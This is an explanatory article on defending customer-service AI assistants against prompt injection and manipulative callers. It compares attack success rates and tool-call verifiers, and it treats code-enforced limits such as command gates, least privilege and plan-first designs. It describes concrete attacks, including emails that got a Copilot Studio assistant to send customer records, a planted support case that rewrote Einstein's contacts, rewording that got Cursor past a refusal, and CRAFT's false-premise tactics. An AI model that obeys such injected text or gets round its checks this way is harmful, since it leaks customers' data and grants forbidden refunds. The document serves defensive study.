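Anthropic's published attack success rates have fallen quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. For Claude Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5% on the same test. Within fifteen attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

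The figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 are not directly comparable. According to TechFeed, Anthropic retired an older benchmark because its models had nearly reached a perfect score. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that attacks on that benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time in one attempt and almost never within a hundred. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the American CAISI. Because Anthropic helped build the test that its own model won, an outside comparison would be more convincing. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

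The results also vary with what the model is doing. VentureBeat found in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that 200 attempts in a coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Attacks in coding succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.6, but the attacker in the Opus 4.8 test adapted its messages to the model. VentureBeat gives the success rate for single attempts in that test as 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios.

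None of these environments is a shop's chat window, and the tests measure indirect injection rather than direct attempts by callers. A model can learn to ignore every instruction in a web page, but it has to follow most of what a caller asks. The results from Guo and colleagues' paid attackers are a closer guide to direct attempts, and those attackers succeeded more often than one would expect from the headline figures for Opus 5.

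### Guardrails, whole conversations and limits on attempts

A guardrail that checks the caller's messages can stop an obvious attack with little overhead. In its post, OpenAI is sceptical of relying on such filters because they usually miss a fully developed attack. Recognising such an attack is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do it.

An output check reads the draft reply, so it could have stopped DPD's chatbot from swearing no matter how Beauchamp had asked for it. But it can't verify that an account balance belongs to the caller unless the software also passes it the caller's identity.

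A check on tool calls acts closest to the point where damage occurs, but some operators have left it out. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity showed a support assistant he had built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and modelled on one used by the consultancy McKinsey. SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025) reports that he emailed it customer queries containing instructions, and that it emailed back records from the customer database. He said such assistants often filter inputs and outputs, "but there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". Microsoft fixed the flaw, at least for the wording he had used.

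Some tool-call checks use the model's own behaviour as evidence. MELON, a defence against indirect injection, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from an instruction in the results, since the second run didn't include the user's request.

A check on single messages can miss an attack that a caller spreads over several. The caller may mention a husband in one message, say he is in hospital in the next, and ask for his balance in the third. Guo and colleagues' output monitor therefore reads the entire conversation along with the ranking of instructions, and scores from 1 to 5 how well the latest reply follows them. This requires another model run for every reply.

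Repeated attempts also reveal an attacker. The people Guo and colleagues paid made 33 to 52 attempts per task on average, far more than a customer with a late parcel is likely to make. An operator can cap failures per account, as the utility's billing line did by blocking callers after three failed identity checks. Code can easily count failed identity checks, but a model has to label manipulative questions before they can be counted, and honest customers also rephrase their questions when they get a poor answer. Handing the conversation to a member of staff after several refusals would harm those customers less than blocking them.

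A caller can also start again from another account or a chat window that requires no login. To count attempts across accounts, the operator has to link them by device, phone number or similar wording. That would catch some organised probing, but would also group together people who share a phone or an office network. Guo and colleagues tested neither kind of cap, so their figures don't show how much one would reduce the attackers' success.

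### PolicyGuard

Kang and colleagues designed PolicyGuard mainly for cases where the customer is honest but the assistant skips steps. It checks tool calls with a second model, the verifier. The verifier receives the proposed call, the company's full policy, a checklist for that tool, and the whole conversation so far, including earlier tool results. A model generates the checklist from the policy in advance. The verifier marks each item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the assistant's model one to three sentences explaining what is missing, for example that the customer has not yet confirmed the booking.

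The verifier checks the assistant only when it is about to change something. In the airline test, that meant booking or cancelling a flight, changing a reservation's flights, passengers or baggage, or sending a compensation certificate. It does not check look-ups or promises the assistant makes in conversation. PolicyGuard would therefore not stop an assistant from reading Ben's transactions to Ana, or from giving the wrong answer that Moffatt received.

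Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The right outcome is a refusal in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and a change to the records in the other 26. Each task ran four times, and the main score counts only tasks that succeeded all four times. Each cell below gives the score without PolicyGuard, then with it.

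| Model in the assistant and the verifier | All tasks | Refusals | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% → 58% | 75% → 100% | 19% → 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 96% → 100% | 50% → 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 75% → 100% | 23% → 23% |

The overall gain and the gain in refusals are statistically significant, but the gain in changes is not. Even with the verifier, GPT 5.4 failed 42% of the tasks at least once in four runs.

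A comparison with ToolGuard, a rival method, supports the argument that whatever applies the policy needs to read the conversation. ToolGuard turns the policy into code that has no access to the conversation. It raised GPT 5.4's score by 6 points but lowered Sonnet 4.6's by 14 and Gemini's by 4, because it blocked legitimate changes. When the researchers removed the dialogue from a simpler version of PolicyGuard, its refusals stayed nearly perfect, but all 104 runs that required a change failed. GPT 5.4's score rose by 4 points when it reviewed its own tool calls with the same policy and checklist, compared with 12 points when the separate verifier was used.

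The verifier barely helped outside the airline tasks, raising the overall score by about one percentage point, or one task out of 114, in both the retail and telecom parts. With GPT 5.4, it also lengthened the average task from 32 to 45 seconds. A typical approved check took about 8 seconds, which is a long silence on the telephone. A smaller verifier cut the check to under 3 seconds but halved the overall gain.

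Some of its mistakes were odd. In one Gemini run, the verifier blocked a change after the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", because the reply was not the bare word "yes". The generated checklist allowed some customers three free bags where the policy allows four. In another case, the verifier accepted the assistant's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, but the card's balance was too low and the booking system rejected the payment.

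The researchers also tested whether a lie could get past the verifier. They instructed the simulated customer to insist that a supervisor had already approved the request by telephone. Without PolicyGuard, GPT 5.4 handled 18 of the 24 refusal tasks correctly in all four runs, the same number as without the lie. With PolicyGuard, the number fell from 24 to 21. The lie, or chance variation between runs, halved PolicyGuard's advantage. When the customer instead claimed to have completed the identity check earlier, GPT 5.4 got 23 right with PolicyGuard and 17 without it.

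Kang and colleagues attribute the verifier's refusal to an instruction to rely only on values confirmed by tool results. But an instruction cannot guarantee that a model will comply. Every run also used the same lie, whereas a determined caller would revise it after a refusal.

### Attackers who study the defence

A guardrail that is a model can be deceived in the same way as the model it protects. At the same Black Hat conference, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury called guardrails "soft" because attackers can get around them, and urged developers to use hard boundaries instead. He doubted that Microsoft's repair of Copilot Studio had solved the problem, since an attacker could reword the instructions. Zenity sells security for such systems, but researchers at the model developers have produced stronger evidence for his view.

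Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. A program proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising ones. More than 500 people also attacked some of the same defences in an online competition. Most of the twelve defences failed in over 90% of test cases.

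Prompts that mark or repeat the trusted instructions had let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks, but they let through more than 95% of adaptive ones. For one model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors, including Google's Model Armor, failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who did not know how it worked and 95% of the time against one who did. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks.

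Nasr and colleagues favoured the attacker by assuming ample computing power and giving their program the detectors' confidence scores, which a bank would not show to a caller. But the human attackers had only limited information and feedback, and still broke every defence they tried. On a shared subset of cases, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Operators therefore can't count on secrecy to keep a guardrail effective.

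The paper is more favourable to training. It argues that training on a fixed set of attacks does not protect against new ones, and that only training which keeps searching for new attacks has produced real robustness. Five months later, Guo and colleagues trained a model this way, then trained a new attacking model against it. The attacker's success rate started low but climbed steadily, so the improved model was harder to break but could still be broken.

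OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). But it expects a cycle of detection and rapid countermeasures to reduce the risk in practice, The Decoder reports. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes this cycle for the company's web browser. An automated attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the model against it, and records of the attack help improve monitoring. On this view, a layer of defence is useful even if it eventually fails, because the attacker has to make more attempts, each of which takes effort and leaves evidence.

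Guo and colleagues offer some support for this. Their output monitor added little against fixed attacks once the model had been trained, but it slowed the attacking model considerably. Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful—but limited", because they stop unsophisticated attempts. How much a second layer adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If two layers each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were unrelated, one attack in a hundred would get past both. The monitor in *IH-Challenge* was the same model as the one it checked. It reduced the human attackers' success from 11.7% to 7.1% of tasks, so it stopped only about four in ten of the attacks that still worked after training.

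Having time to detect an attack also helps more with some harms than with others. An operator that notices a run of suspicious refunds by evening can stop the next ones and perhaps recover some of the money. If the assistant has read Ben's address to a stranger, finding the conversation that evening does not make the address secret again. OpenAI makes a similar concession for refunds. In its comparison with a human support worker, the company expects customers to sometimes mislead the worker, so it uses separate software to limit how much any one customer can receive.

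## The case for enforcing limits outside the model

The Copilot Studio assistant that Sharbat attacked at Black Hat was Zenity's simplified copy of McKinsey's. It had no separate software to limit what it gave away. According to *AgentFlayer*, Zenity Labs' two-part account of the attack, any email to the support inbox started the assistant. Without needing an employee's approval, it found the customer's representative in a file, fetched the customer's history from a Salesforce database, and emailed the request and that history to the representative.

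The attackers first sent one email that got the assistant to reveal the name of the file and another that got it to list its tools. Using those names, they wrote an email that made it send them the whole file, about ten rows, and then another that made it send customer records. According to the text of Zenity Labs' account, it sent dozens of records, as many as would fit into one email, although a heading refers to the company's entire customer database. Mitchell (2025) reports in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that the database was a Salesforce sandbox, a test environment, so no real customer's data got out.

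Other filters could not reliably have made up for the missing check on tool calls. An input filter would have had to recognise the attack in an inbox meant for strangers' requests. A filter on the assistant's replies would have had little to check, because the data left through the email tool. Filters also depend on wording. SC Media reports that in the same Black Hat talk, Zenity's Marina Simakov asked the coding tool Cursor to find secret keys, and it refused. It complied when she asked it to find "apples", which she had defined to include the keys.

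Zenity reported the Copilot Studio flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 reward. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity Labs' tests suggest it was mainly a classifier that recognises injections. A classifier doesn't change what the tools can do, which supports Bargury's doubts about the fix.

The demonstration is also evidence of careless configuration. On a product page, Zenity itself calls the assistant misconfigured, because anonymous senders could trigger something with privileged permissions. It is unclear how common such misconfiguration is. Mitchell repeats Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public assistants remain open to similar attacks, but *Pwn the Enterprise*, a post by the speakers, says only that they found that many public assistants on the internet. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* describes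 a separate demonstration in which a simple injection made another Copilot Studio assistant disclose several customers' records against its core instruction.

Two limits in ordinary software would have stopped the Zenity attack. The assistant's job was to forward requests inside the company, so the email tool could have accepted only staff addresses as recipients. The database tool could have returned only the records of the account that the email came from. An attacker can forge a sender's address, but then one customer's records would have gone to an employee. The emails might have misled the model just as much, but it could not have sent anything to the attacker.

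### Assuming that the attacker controls the model

People who favour limits outside the model assume that somebody will eventually talk the model into anything. At the same conference, Rich Harang of the chip maker Nvidia advised developers to design for a vulnerable model, and added, "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it". David C suggests judging the harm from a successful injection by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. An operator can go through the tools one by one and ask what a stranger could do with each. A tool that can read only the caller's own balance cannot return anyone else's, however the request is worded.

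David C therefore wants designers to focus on safeguards that limit what the system can do without using a language model. He notes that OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, ranks prompt injection first among attacks on language-model applications. He also cites a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a support inbox has no right to read the customer database, so an assistant reading that email should not have that right either.

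This rule is stricter than limiting the assistant to the rights of whoever is logged in. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes an attack on Einstein, Salesforce's assistant for sales staff, in which the attacker submitted a support case containing instructions through a public web form. When an employee later asked Einstein about open cases, those instructions made it replace all the contacts' email addresses with the attacker's. A check of the employee's permissions would not have stopped this if the employee was allowed to edit contacts. Under Willison and Bista's rule, Einstein would have lost the right to edit contacts once it read the stranger's case. But support staff read strangers' messages all day, and an assistant that can't change anything after reading one would have limited use for them.

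Bhattarai and Vu give the more formal version of the argument. They consider systems that take in untrusted text, can read privileged data and can act on the outside world. In such a system, they argue, training makes attacks rarer, but security still depends on whether someone finds a wording that works. Their alternative is a "command gate", which handles each action in three steps:

1. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, with its parameters in a fixed format.
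2. A checker with no language model in it computes σ(action, parameters, context), where the context includes the caller's identity and the session. The result is "allow" or "deny".
3. If the result is "allow", other software turns the proposal into a real tool call. The model never issues the call itself.

If σ is correct and every call goes through the gate, nothing the model writes can cause a denied action. This is true almost by definition, no matter how clever the attacker is or how easily the model is manipulated. It is still difficult to write σ correctly and supply it with true facts.

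Bhattarai and Vu argue that better training will not make the gate unnecessary, because even a well-meaning model cannot verify who wrote a sentence when attackers can forge the markers of authorship. They add that a 5% attack success rate is too high when one success can expose a password. Attacks on the best models now succeed much less than 5% of the time in their developers' tests, which weakens the example. Bhattarai and Vu's position paper is about scientific assistants, and it sets targets for the gate but reports no measurements of one.

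### What the server settles for each caller

In design B, Ana's bank takes her account number from the login, so the model cannot supply Ben's. Some tools still need a number from the model, because Ana may have several cards or orders. The tool's code then looks up who owns that card or order and compares the owner with the customer logged in to the session. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a test of building complete assistants, one submission's code includes a comment that an order number "is not an identity credential". Order numbers appear on parcels and receipts, and anyone who sees one can give it to an assistant.

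A programmer can forget that comparison in one tool out of fifteen. Credentials provide a second barrier. The server can issue a credential for Ana's session that the database accepts only for account 1001 and that expires after, say, fifteen minutes. Tools then use this credential instead of the assistant's own, which works for every account, and a faulty tool that requests account 2002 gets an error. The short lifetime also reduces the damage if somebody steals a log that contains the credential.

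Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend the same principle, least privilege, for a booking assistant. In their example, a user asks what a friend has booked this week, supposedly to plan a surprise party. The assistant can't find out because it has only the user's own access to the calendar. They expect this restriction not to make the assistant less useful. That is true for most callers, but a carer who manages a parent's account would lose access unless the operator records the permission where code can read it.

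The next measure limits what a permitted call returns. To tell Ana where her new card is, the model needs the delivery status and perhaps the date, but not the card number, her date of birth or staff notes about her. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) puts this measure in a policy layer between the model and its tools. The layer removes some fields, masks others and checks changes to records. Nubank trims its results because surplus fields mislead the model, but trimming also improves security, because someone else using Ana's phone can't talk the assistant into reading out a field it never received.

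Data can also leak after the model has finished its reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attacker who tricks a customer into pasting text that makes the assistant look up the customer's own data, which the permission checks allow, and put it into the address of an image on the attacker's server. If the chat window loads images automatically, the customer's browser sends the data to the attacker without a click. The chat window should therefore treat each reply as untrusted. It can display plain text, block outside images, and allow links only to the company's own pages.

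### Refund and change rules as code

Ana may own an order and still not be entitled to a refund. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote such rules for the simulated shop, airline and telephone company of τ²-bench, the set of customer-service tasks on which Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard. They used Lean, a programming language whose programs can carry machine-checked proofs. The three policies come to 45 rules in 583 lines. For a proposed call c, the decision is:

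D(c) = allow ⇔ (p₁ or p₂ or …) and (r₁ and r₂ and …) and not (f₁ or f₂ or …) and no error

Each p is a permit, such as "customers may exchange delivered items". Each r is a requirement, such as that the order belongs to the logged-in customer or that the customer confirmed the exchange. Each f is a prohibition. The call goes ahead only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds and no prohibition applies. A missing or malformed fact causes an error and the call fails, so an attacker cannot get a call approved by removing information.

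The rules can also refer to earlier events, such as whether the assistant looked up an order before changing it. A customer's confirmation covers one exact action, with the details the customer saw, and can be used only once. A yes to a £20 refund therefore can't authorise one for £200. Before a tool runs, the software records that the action is under way, so if the connection then fails and nobody knows whether the money went out, the assistant can't simply pay it again.

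Sankar and colleagues ran each of the 278 tasks with five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Without the checks, the models made at least 33 forbidden changes, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With the checks, they made none, which the design guarantees because the same rules define a violation and block it. Task success is more informative. It fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the assistant received an explanation of each refusal, a difference that could be due to chance. When refusals came without an explanation, it fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

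In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote the rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. On average, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four runs rose from 58.0% to 67.3% for airline tasks and from 71.9% to 74.6% for retail tasks, but Gemini's airline score fell from 76% to 68%. With 32 assistants running at once, a typical check took less than a millisecond, whereas PolicyGuard's second model took about eight seconds.

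These results counter part of Kang and colleagues' case for a model that reads the conversation. Sankar's and Palumbo's rules can use a record of earlier events, which ToolGuard's code lacks. But someone or something still has to turn the conversation into facts the rules can use. Some of Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling, and code cannot tell whether that reason is true. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, a separate model call stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, though a real shop could use a button instead.

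Datalog is also suited to tracing where information came from. One of Palumbo and colleagues' rules blocks an email to an outside address if the message depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. They tested it with GPT-4.1-mini, an older small model, and a document containing planted instructions. With only a warning in the prompt, the model sent secret files to the attacker in all five trials. The rule stopped all five and let the harmless emails through. It would also have stopped the attack on Zenity's replica. But a shop that answers customers by email could not use the rule unchanged, because an ordinary answer about an order also combines a stranger's message with private data and goes to an outside address. The shop's rule would have to check that the data belongs to the recipient.

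### Planning before reading untrusted text

The checks described so far apply to each call after the model has proposed it. Other designs prevent untrusted text from influencing which calls the model proposes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such patterns, based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

In the simplest planning pattern, plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything they return, so a planted instruction can't add a call. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by placeholder names, and ordinary software inserts the real values when a tool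 runs. For large collections of documents, the map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate quarantined model, so a malicious document affects only its own result.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, goes further. Its privileged model writes a short program in a restricted language. Willison explains that this language lets the system follow each piece of data through the program and mark anything from an untrusted source. The system can then refuse a call because of where an input came from, even if the call was part of the plan.

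Suppose Ana asks a shop to refund a kettle that arrived broken, and someone has hidden an instruction in the courier's damage report to pay the money to a gift card. The privileged model sees only Ana's request and the list of tools, and writes something like this:

```
order  = find_my_order("kettle")
report = get_damage_report(order)
broken = quarantined_model("Did it arrive broken?", report)
if broken == "yes":
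    refund(order)
```

Ordinary software runs the program. The first line searches only Ana's orders, because the server has taken her identity from the login. The second fetches the report, which contains the hidden instruction. The quarantined model reads the report and may well follow the instruction, but it has no refund tool, and the software accepts only "yes" or "no" from it. The refund tool has no field for a gift card. Its code checks that the order is Ana's, that it is recent enough and that the shop hasn't already refunded it. The tool then requires Ana to confirm on screen and refunds the purchase to the original card.

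The hidden instruction can still change the answer from "no" to "yes", which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering. A fixed plan determines which calls can run and in what order, but untrusted text can still influence the plan's conditions and the values passed to its calls. Here, at worst, Ana gets a refund for a kettle that was not broken. In other tasks the value matters more. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a user asks an assistant to find a friend's payment details on a website and send $50, so the untrusted page has to supply the destination of the payment. The paper's design lets the planning model approve such flows in advance, which weakens the guarantee.

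If Ana herself is dishonest, planning first does not help, because the privileged model has to read her message. She may get it to write a program that refunds Ben's order, but the ownership check in the refund tool would reject the call, with or without a plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that plan-then-execute does not stop injections in the user's own message. Plan-first designs are more useful against planted emails and delivery notes than against callers who probe the assistant.

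For a furniture shop's chatbot, they suggest two other patterns. In the action-selector pattern, the software compares the customer's message with a list of approved requests and runs the closest match, if one is close enough. The model never sees the result. In context minimisation, the model first turns the message into a database query, and the software then deletes the message before the model writes the reply. If a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to give a huge discount, the model can't see that instruction when it writes the offer. This might have prevented the one-dollar Tahoe offer. It also makes conversations stiffer, because the reply can't address anything the query left out.

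Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool results, to measure the downsides of controls on information flow. The assistant ran on GPT-4o. In every row below, the software also reminded the model of the user's request after each batch of tool results. An attack counts as successful only if it took effect.

| Added protection | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success, share of attacked runs |
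|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The tool filter has a model choose the permitted tools from the user's request alone, so planted text cannot change the choice. An attack can still work if it needs only the permitted tools. The FIDES policy, taken from an earlier system, blocks any consequential call once untrusted text has entered the context. It stops nearly everything, including most useful work. Palumbo and colleagues' own provenance policy checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so it can allow a payment even after the model has read a suspicious document.

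Bhattarai and Vu set a target of less than a 10% loss in task success. Sankar and colleagues' checks on customer-service calls met it, but both policies in the table missed it by a wide margin. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably complete more tasks under the same restrictions. It would probably also resist more of the attacks without the policies, so their benefit could shrink along with the loss in task success.

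Designers are trying to recover some of the lost usefulness. *Twin Agent* (2026) treats the problem as deciding how much information the model that reads untrusted text should pass to the model with the tools. A long message can carry an attack, but a very short one may omit what the second model needs. The system in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) asks a human to approve only the calls that fail the policy check. This limits the number of requests, which matters because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn, tired reviewers approve unsafe actions. Memory adds a further difficulty. *SPA* (2026) points out that a fixed plan for one request does not control what the assistant stores and reuses in a later one.

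### What these limits cannot reach

Code enforces only the rules that somebody has written down correctly. Bhattarai and Vu say the objection they take most seriously is that the gate is hard to design, and they accept that cautious rules will sometimes block legitimate actions. The *τ^τ-Bench* submission with the careful comment about order numbers passed all ten of its own tests but failed about two-fifths of the benchmark's hidden tests, on parts of the policy that its own tests did not cover. The proofs in *LEANGUARD* have the same limitation, because they establish that the software applies the Lean rules faithfully but not that those rules match the company's policy.

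Other rules are hard to write as code. A shop may let staff refund a late return if the customer has had "exceptional circumstances", and no field in the database records whether a flooded kitchen qualifies. Sankar and colleagues formalised only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls could enforce. They also had a model judge whether the assistant had broken the full written policy. The model flagged 9.7% of conversations without the checks and 6.5% with the checks and explanations. Some of the remaining flags were the model's mistakes, and others concerned requirements that the Lean rules did not cover. An operator can send such cases to staff, or let the model decide on refunds up to a cap of, say, £30, though a persuasive liar could still get that amount.

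The checks also permit anything the caller is entitled to do, even if it harms the caller. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorisation security, which is about forbidden actions, from overall safety, which includes harm through permitted ones. The wrong answer Moffatt received caused harm without any forbidden action. Sankar and colleagues found the same gap when they tested their checks on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on assistants. The checks cut the success rate of direct injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. But when the harm was in the text of the reply, they cut the success rate of attacks on the customer-service and travel assistants only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

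In the test that produced the fall to 5.9%, the assistants had permission to read data but not to change it, so the share of harmless tasks they completed also dropped, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telephone company was an exception, because its harmless tasks rarely involved changes. There the assistants completed about 75% of them with or without the checks, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. An assistant that only answers questions can therefore have strict limits and remain almost as useful, but one that changes orders needs finer rules, which take more work to write.

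Off-task talk is even harder to control from outside the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it the largest problem for their furniture shop, assuming that ordinary authentication already protects other customers' orders. A separate classifier can filter out messages that are not about furniture, but it accepts or rejects each message as a whole, so a caller can add a request for a poem to a question about sofas. The action selector would never write the poem, but it would also turn away a customer whose reasonable question about a sofa the developers had not anticipated.

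## Does repeated questioning always succeed in the end?

If no code controls what a caller can access, the model has to decide, and a caller it refuses can ask again. Suppose Ana's bank uses design A, so only the model's refusal keeps Ben's transactions from her. She can persist in three ways. She can send the same message in a new chat, which may get a different answer because most assistants choose each token partly at random. She can reword the message many times. Or she can stay in one conversation and build on earlier answers, for instance by getting the assistant to agree that couples often manage their cards together before she asks about Ben's.

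The belief that a determined caller always gets through has a mathematical basis, but it depends on conditions that real assistants rarely meet.

### The arithmetic of asking again

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of the next, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one succeeds with probability

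1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success (p = 2%), the chance of at least one success is 18% after ten attempts, 87% after a hundred and 98% after two hundred. This is why a cap on attempts helps. For any p above zero, however small, the chance of at least one success approaches 100% as the number of attempts n grows. In design B the tool returns only Ana's own transactions, so p is exactly zero for Ben's, no matter how many questions she asks.

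A published p is usually an average over many targets, such as different customers, rules or forbidden actions, and the formula gives the wrong result when the targets differ. Suppose half of them have p = 4% and the other half have p = 0, which still averages 2%. A hundred attempts break a target in the first half with probability 98% and never break one in the second, so the probability for a target picked at random is 49%, not the 87% the formula gives. A thousand attempts raise it to 50%, the maximum.

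Real targets do not fall into such neat groups. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, as unknown and gives it a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on α and β. With α = 1 and β = 49, for example, the average p is again 2%, but many targets have a p close to zero and a few have one well above the average. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is then n / (n + 49), or 67% for a hundred attempts. Reaching 95% takes about 930 attempts, compared with 149 if every target had p = 2%.

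Repeated attempts against real models also succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of a hundred attempts succeeded 63% of the time. With independent attempts, the second figure would have been 99%.

Variation between targets limits what one stubborn caller can do to one customer, such as Ben, but it protects his bank much less if many callers are dishonest. If a hundred people each try once, and each picks a target at random, each has a 2% chance of success whatever the mix of targets. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is again 87%.

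The number of attempts can also mislead. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a figure for N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ. In one of its own tests, a hundred attempts sent the same text to a model with random token selection turned off, so they were nearly the same attempt repeated. The paper recommends counting the distinct replies before trusting such a figure.

Some successes are also luck. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that a message may work once and then fail, so an attack's success rate can drop sharply when testers require the attack to work repeatedly. One success is enough for a caller who wants Ben's address, but someone who sells a method for obtaining false refunds needs it to work for the buyers too.

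### The first reply in ten kinds of business

The value of p for a customer-service assistant varies a great deal, as a benchmark from December 2025 illustrates. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 messages from customers who wanted money or favours that the rules did not allow. The messages covered ten kinds of business and five types of tactic. Five models, without tools, each replied once to every message. Two judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far it went along with the customer, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

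The airline assistant gave in most often, in about 56% of the scored replies. The hotel front desk followed at 28%, then the bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline at 13% to 17%, and property, healthcare and second-hand sales at 2% to 6%. These rates are based on about ten messages per business, so the exact order means little, but the airline's rate is far above the others, a difference that an average over all ten businesses would hide.

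After adjusting for the business and the judge, Zhang puts the success rate at 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so newer models are not always more resistant. The judges were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so both helped grade their own replies. All five are now older models.

The most effective tactic, with a success rate of 26.2%, was splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts that the model then put together. Adding pressure or extra conditions at the end of a message succeeded 19.3% of the time, and role play and disguised wording 12.3% each. Direct attacks on the model's instructions, which are close to what Bakke did to the car dealer's chatbot in 2023, had become the weakest of the five tactics by 2025, with a success rate of 10.2%.

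The chatbot had no tools in the test, so it could agree to a refund but could not issue one. The test also stopped at the first reply, so it gives no information about what happens when a caller asks again.

### Four tries at an airline's rules

Nakash and colleagues did repeat their attempts. Besides the shop where customers had to authenticate, they tested an airline assistant that had to apply rules on cancellations and changes. Their attack system, CRAFT, divides the work among several models. One reads the company's policy and picks out the passages that would block the request. Another plans a false premise to get round them, and a third lists true facts the caller should avoid mentioning. The last one talks to the assistant for up to 30 turns and adjusts to its replies.

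Each of 20 forbidden airline requests was run four times. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both attacker and assistant. The last column is calculated from the first, using the formula above with n = 4, rather than measured.

| Type of attack | Success in one conversation | Requests that succeeded at least once in four | Formula's prediction for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% | 99.2% |
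| Emotional appeals | 50.0% | 65.0% | 93.8% |
| Direct prompt injection | 47.5% | 70.0% | 92.4% |
| Insistence | 47.5% | 65.0% | 92.4% |
| No strategy | 42.5% | 60.0% | 89.1% |
| A well-known general jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% | 82.1% |

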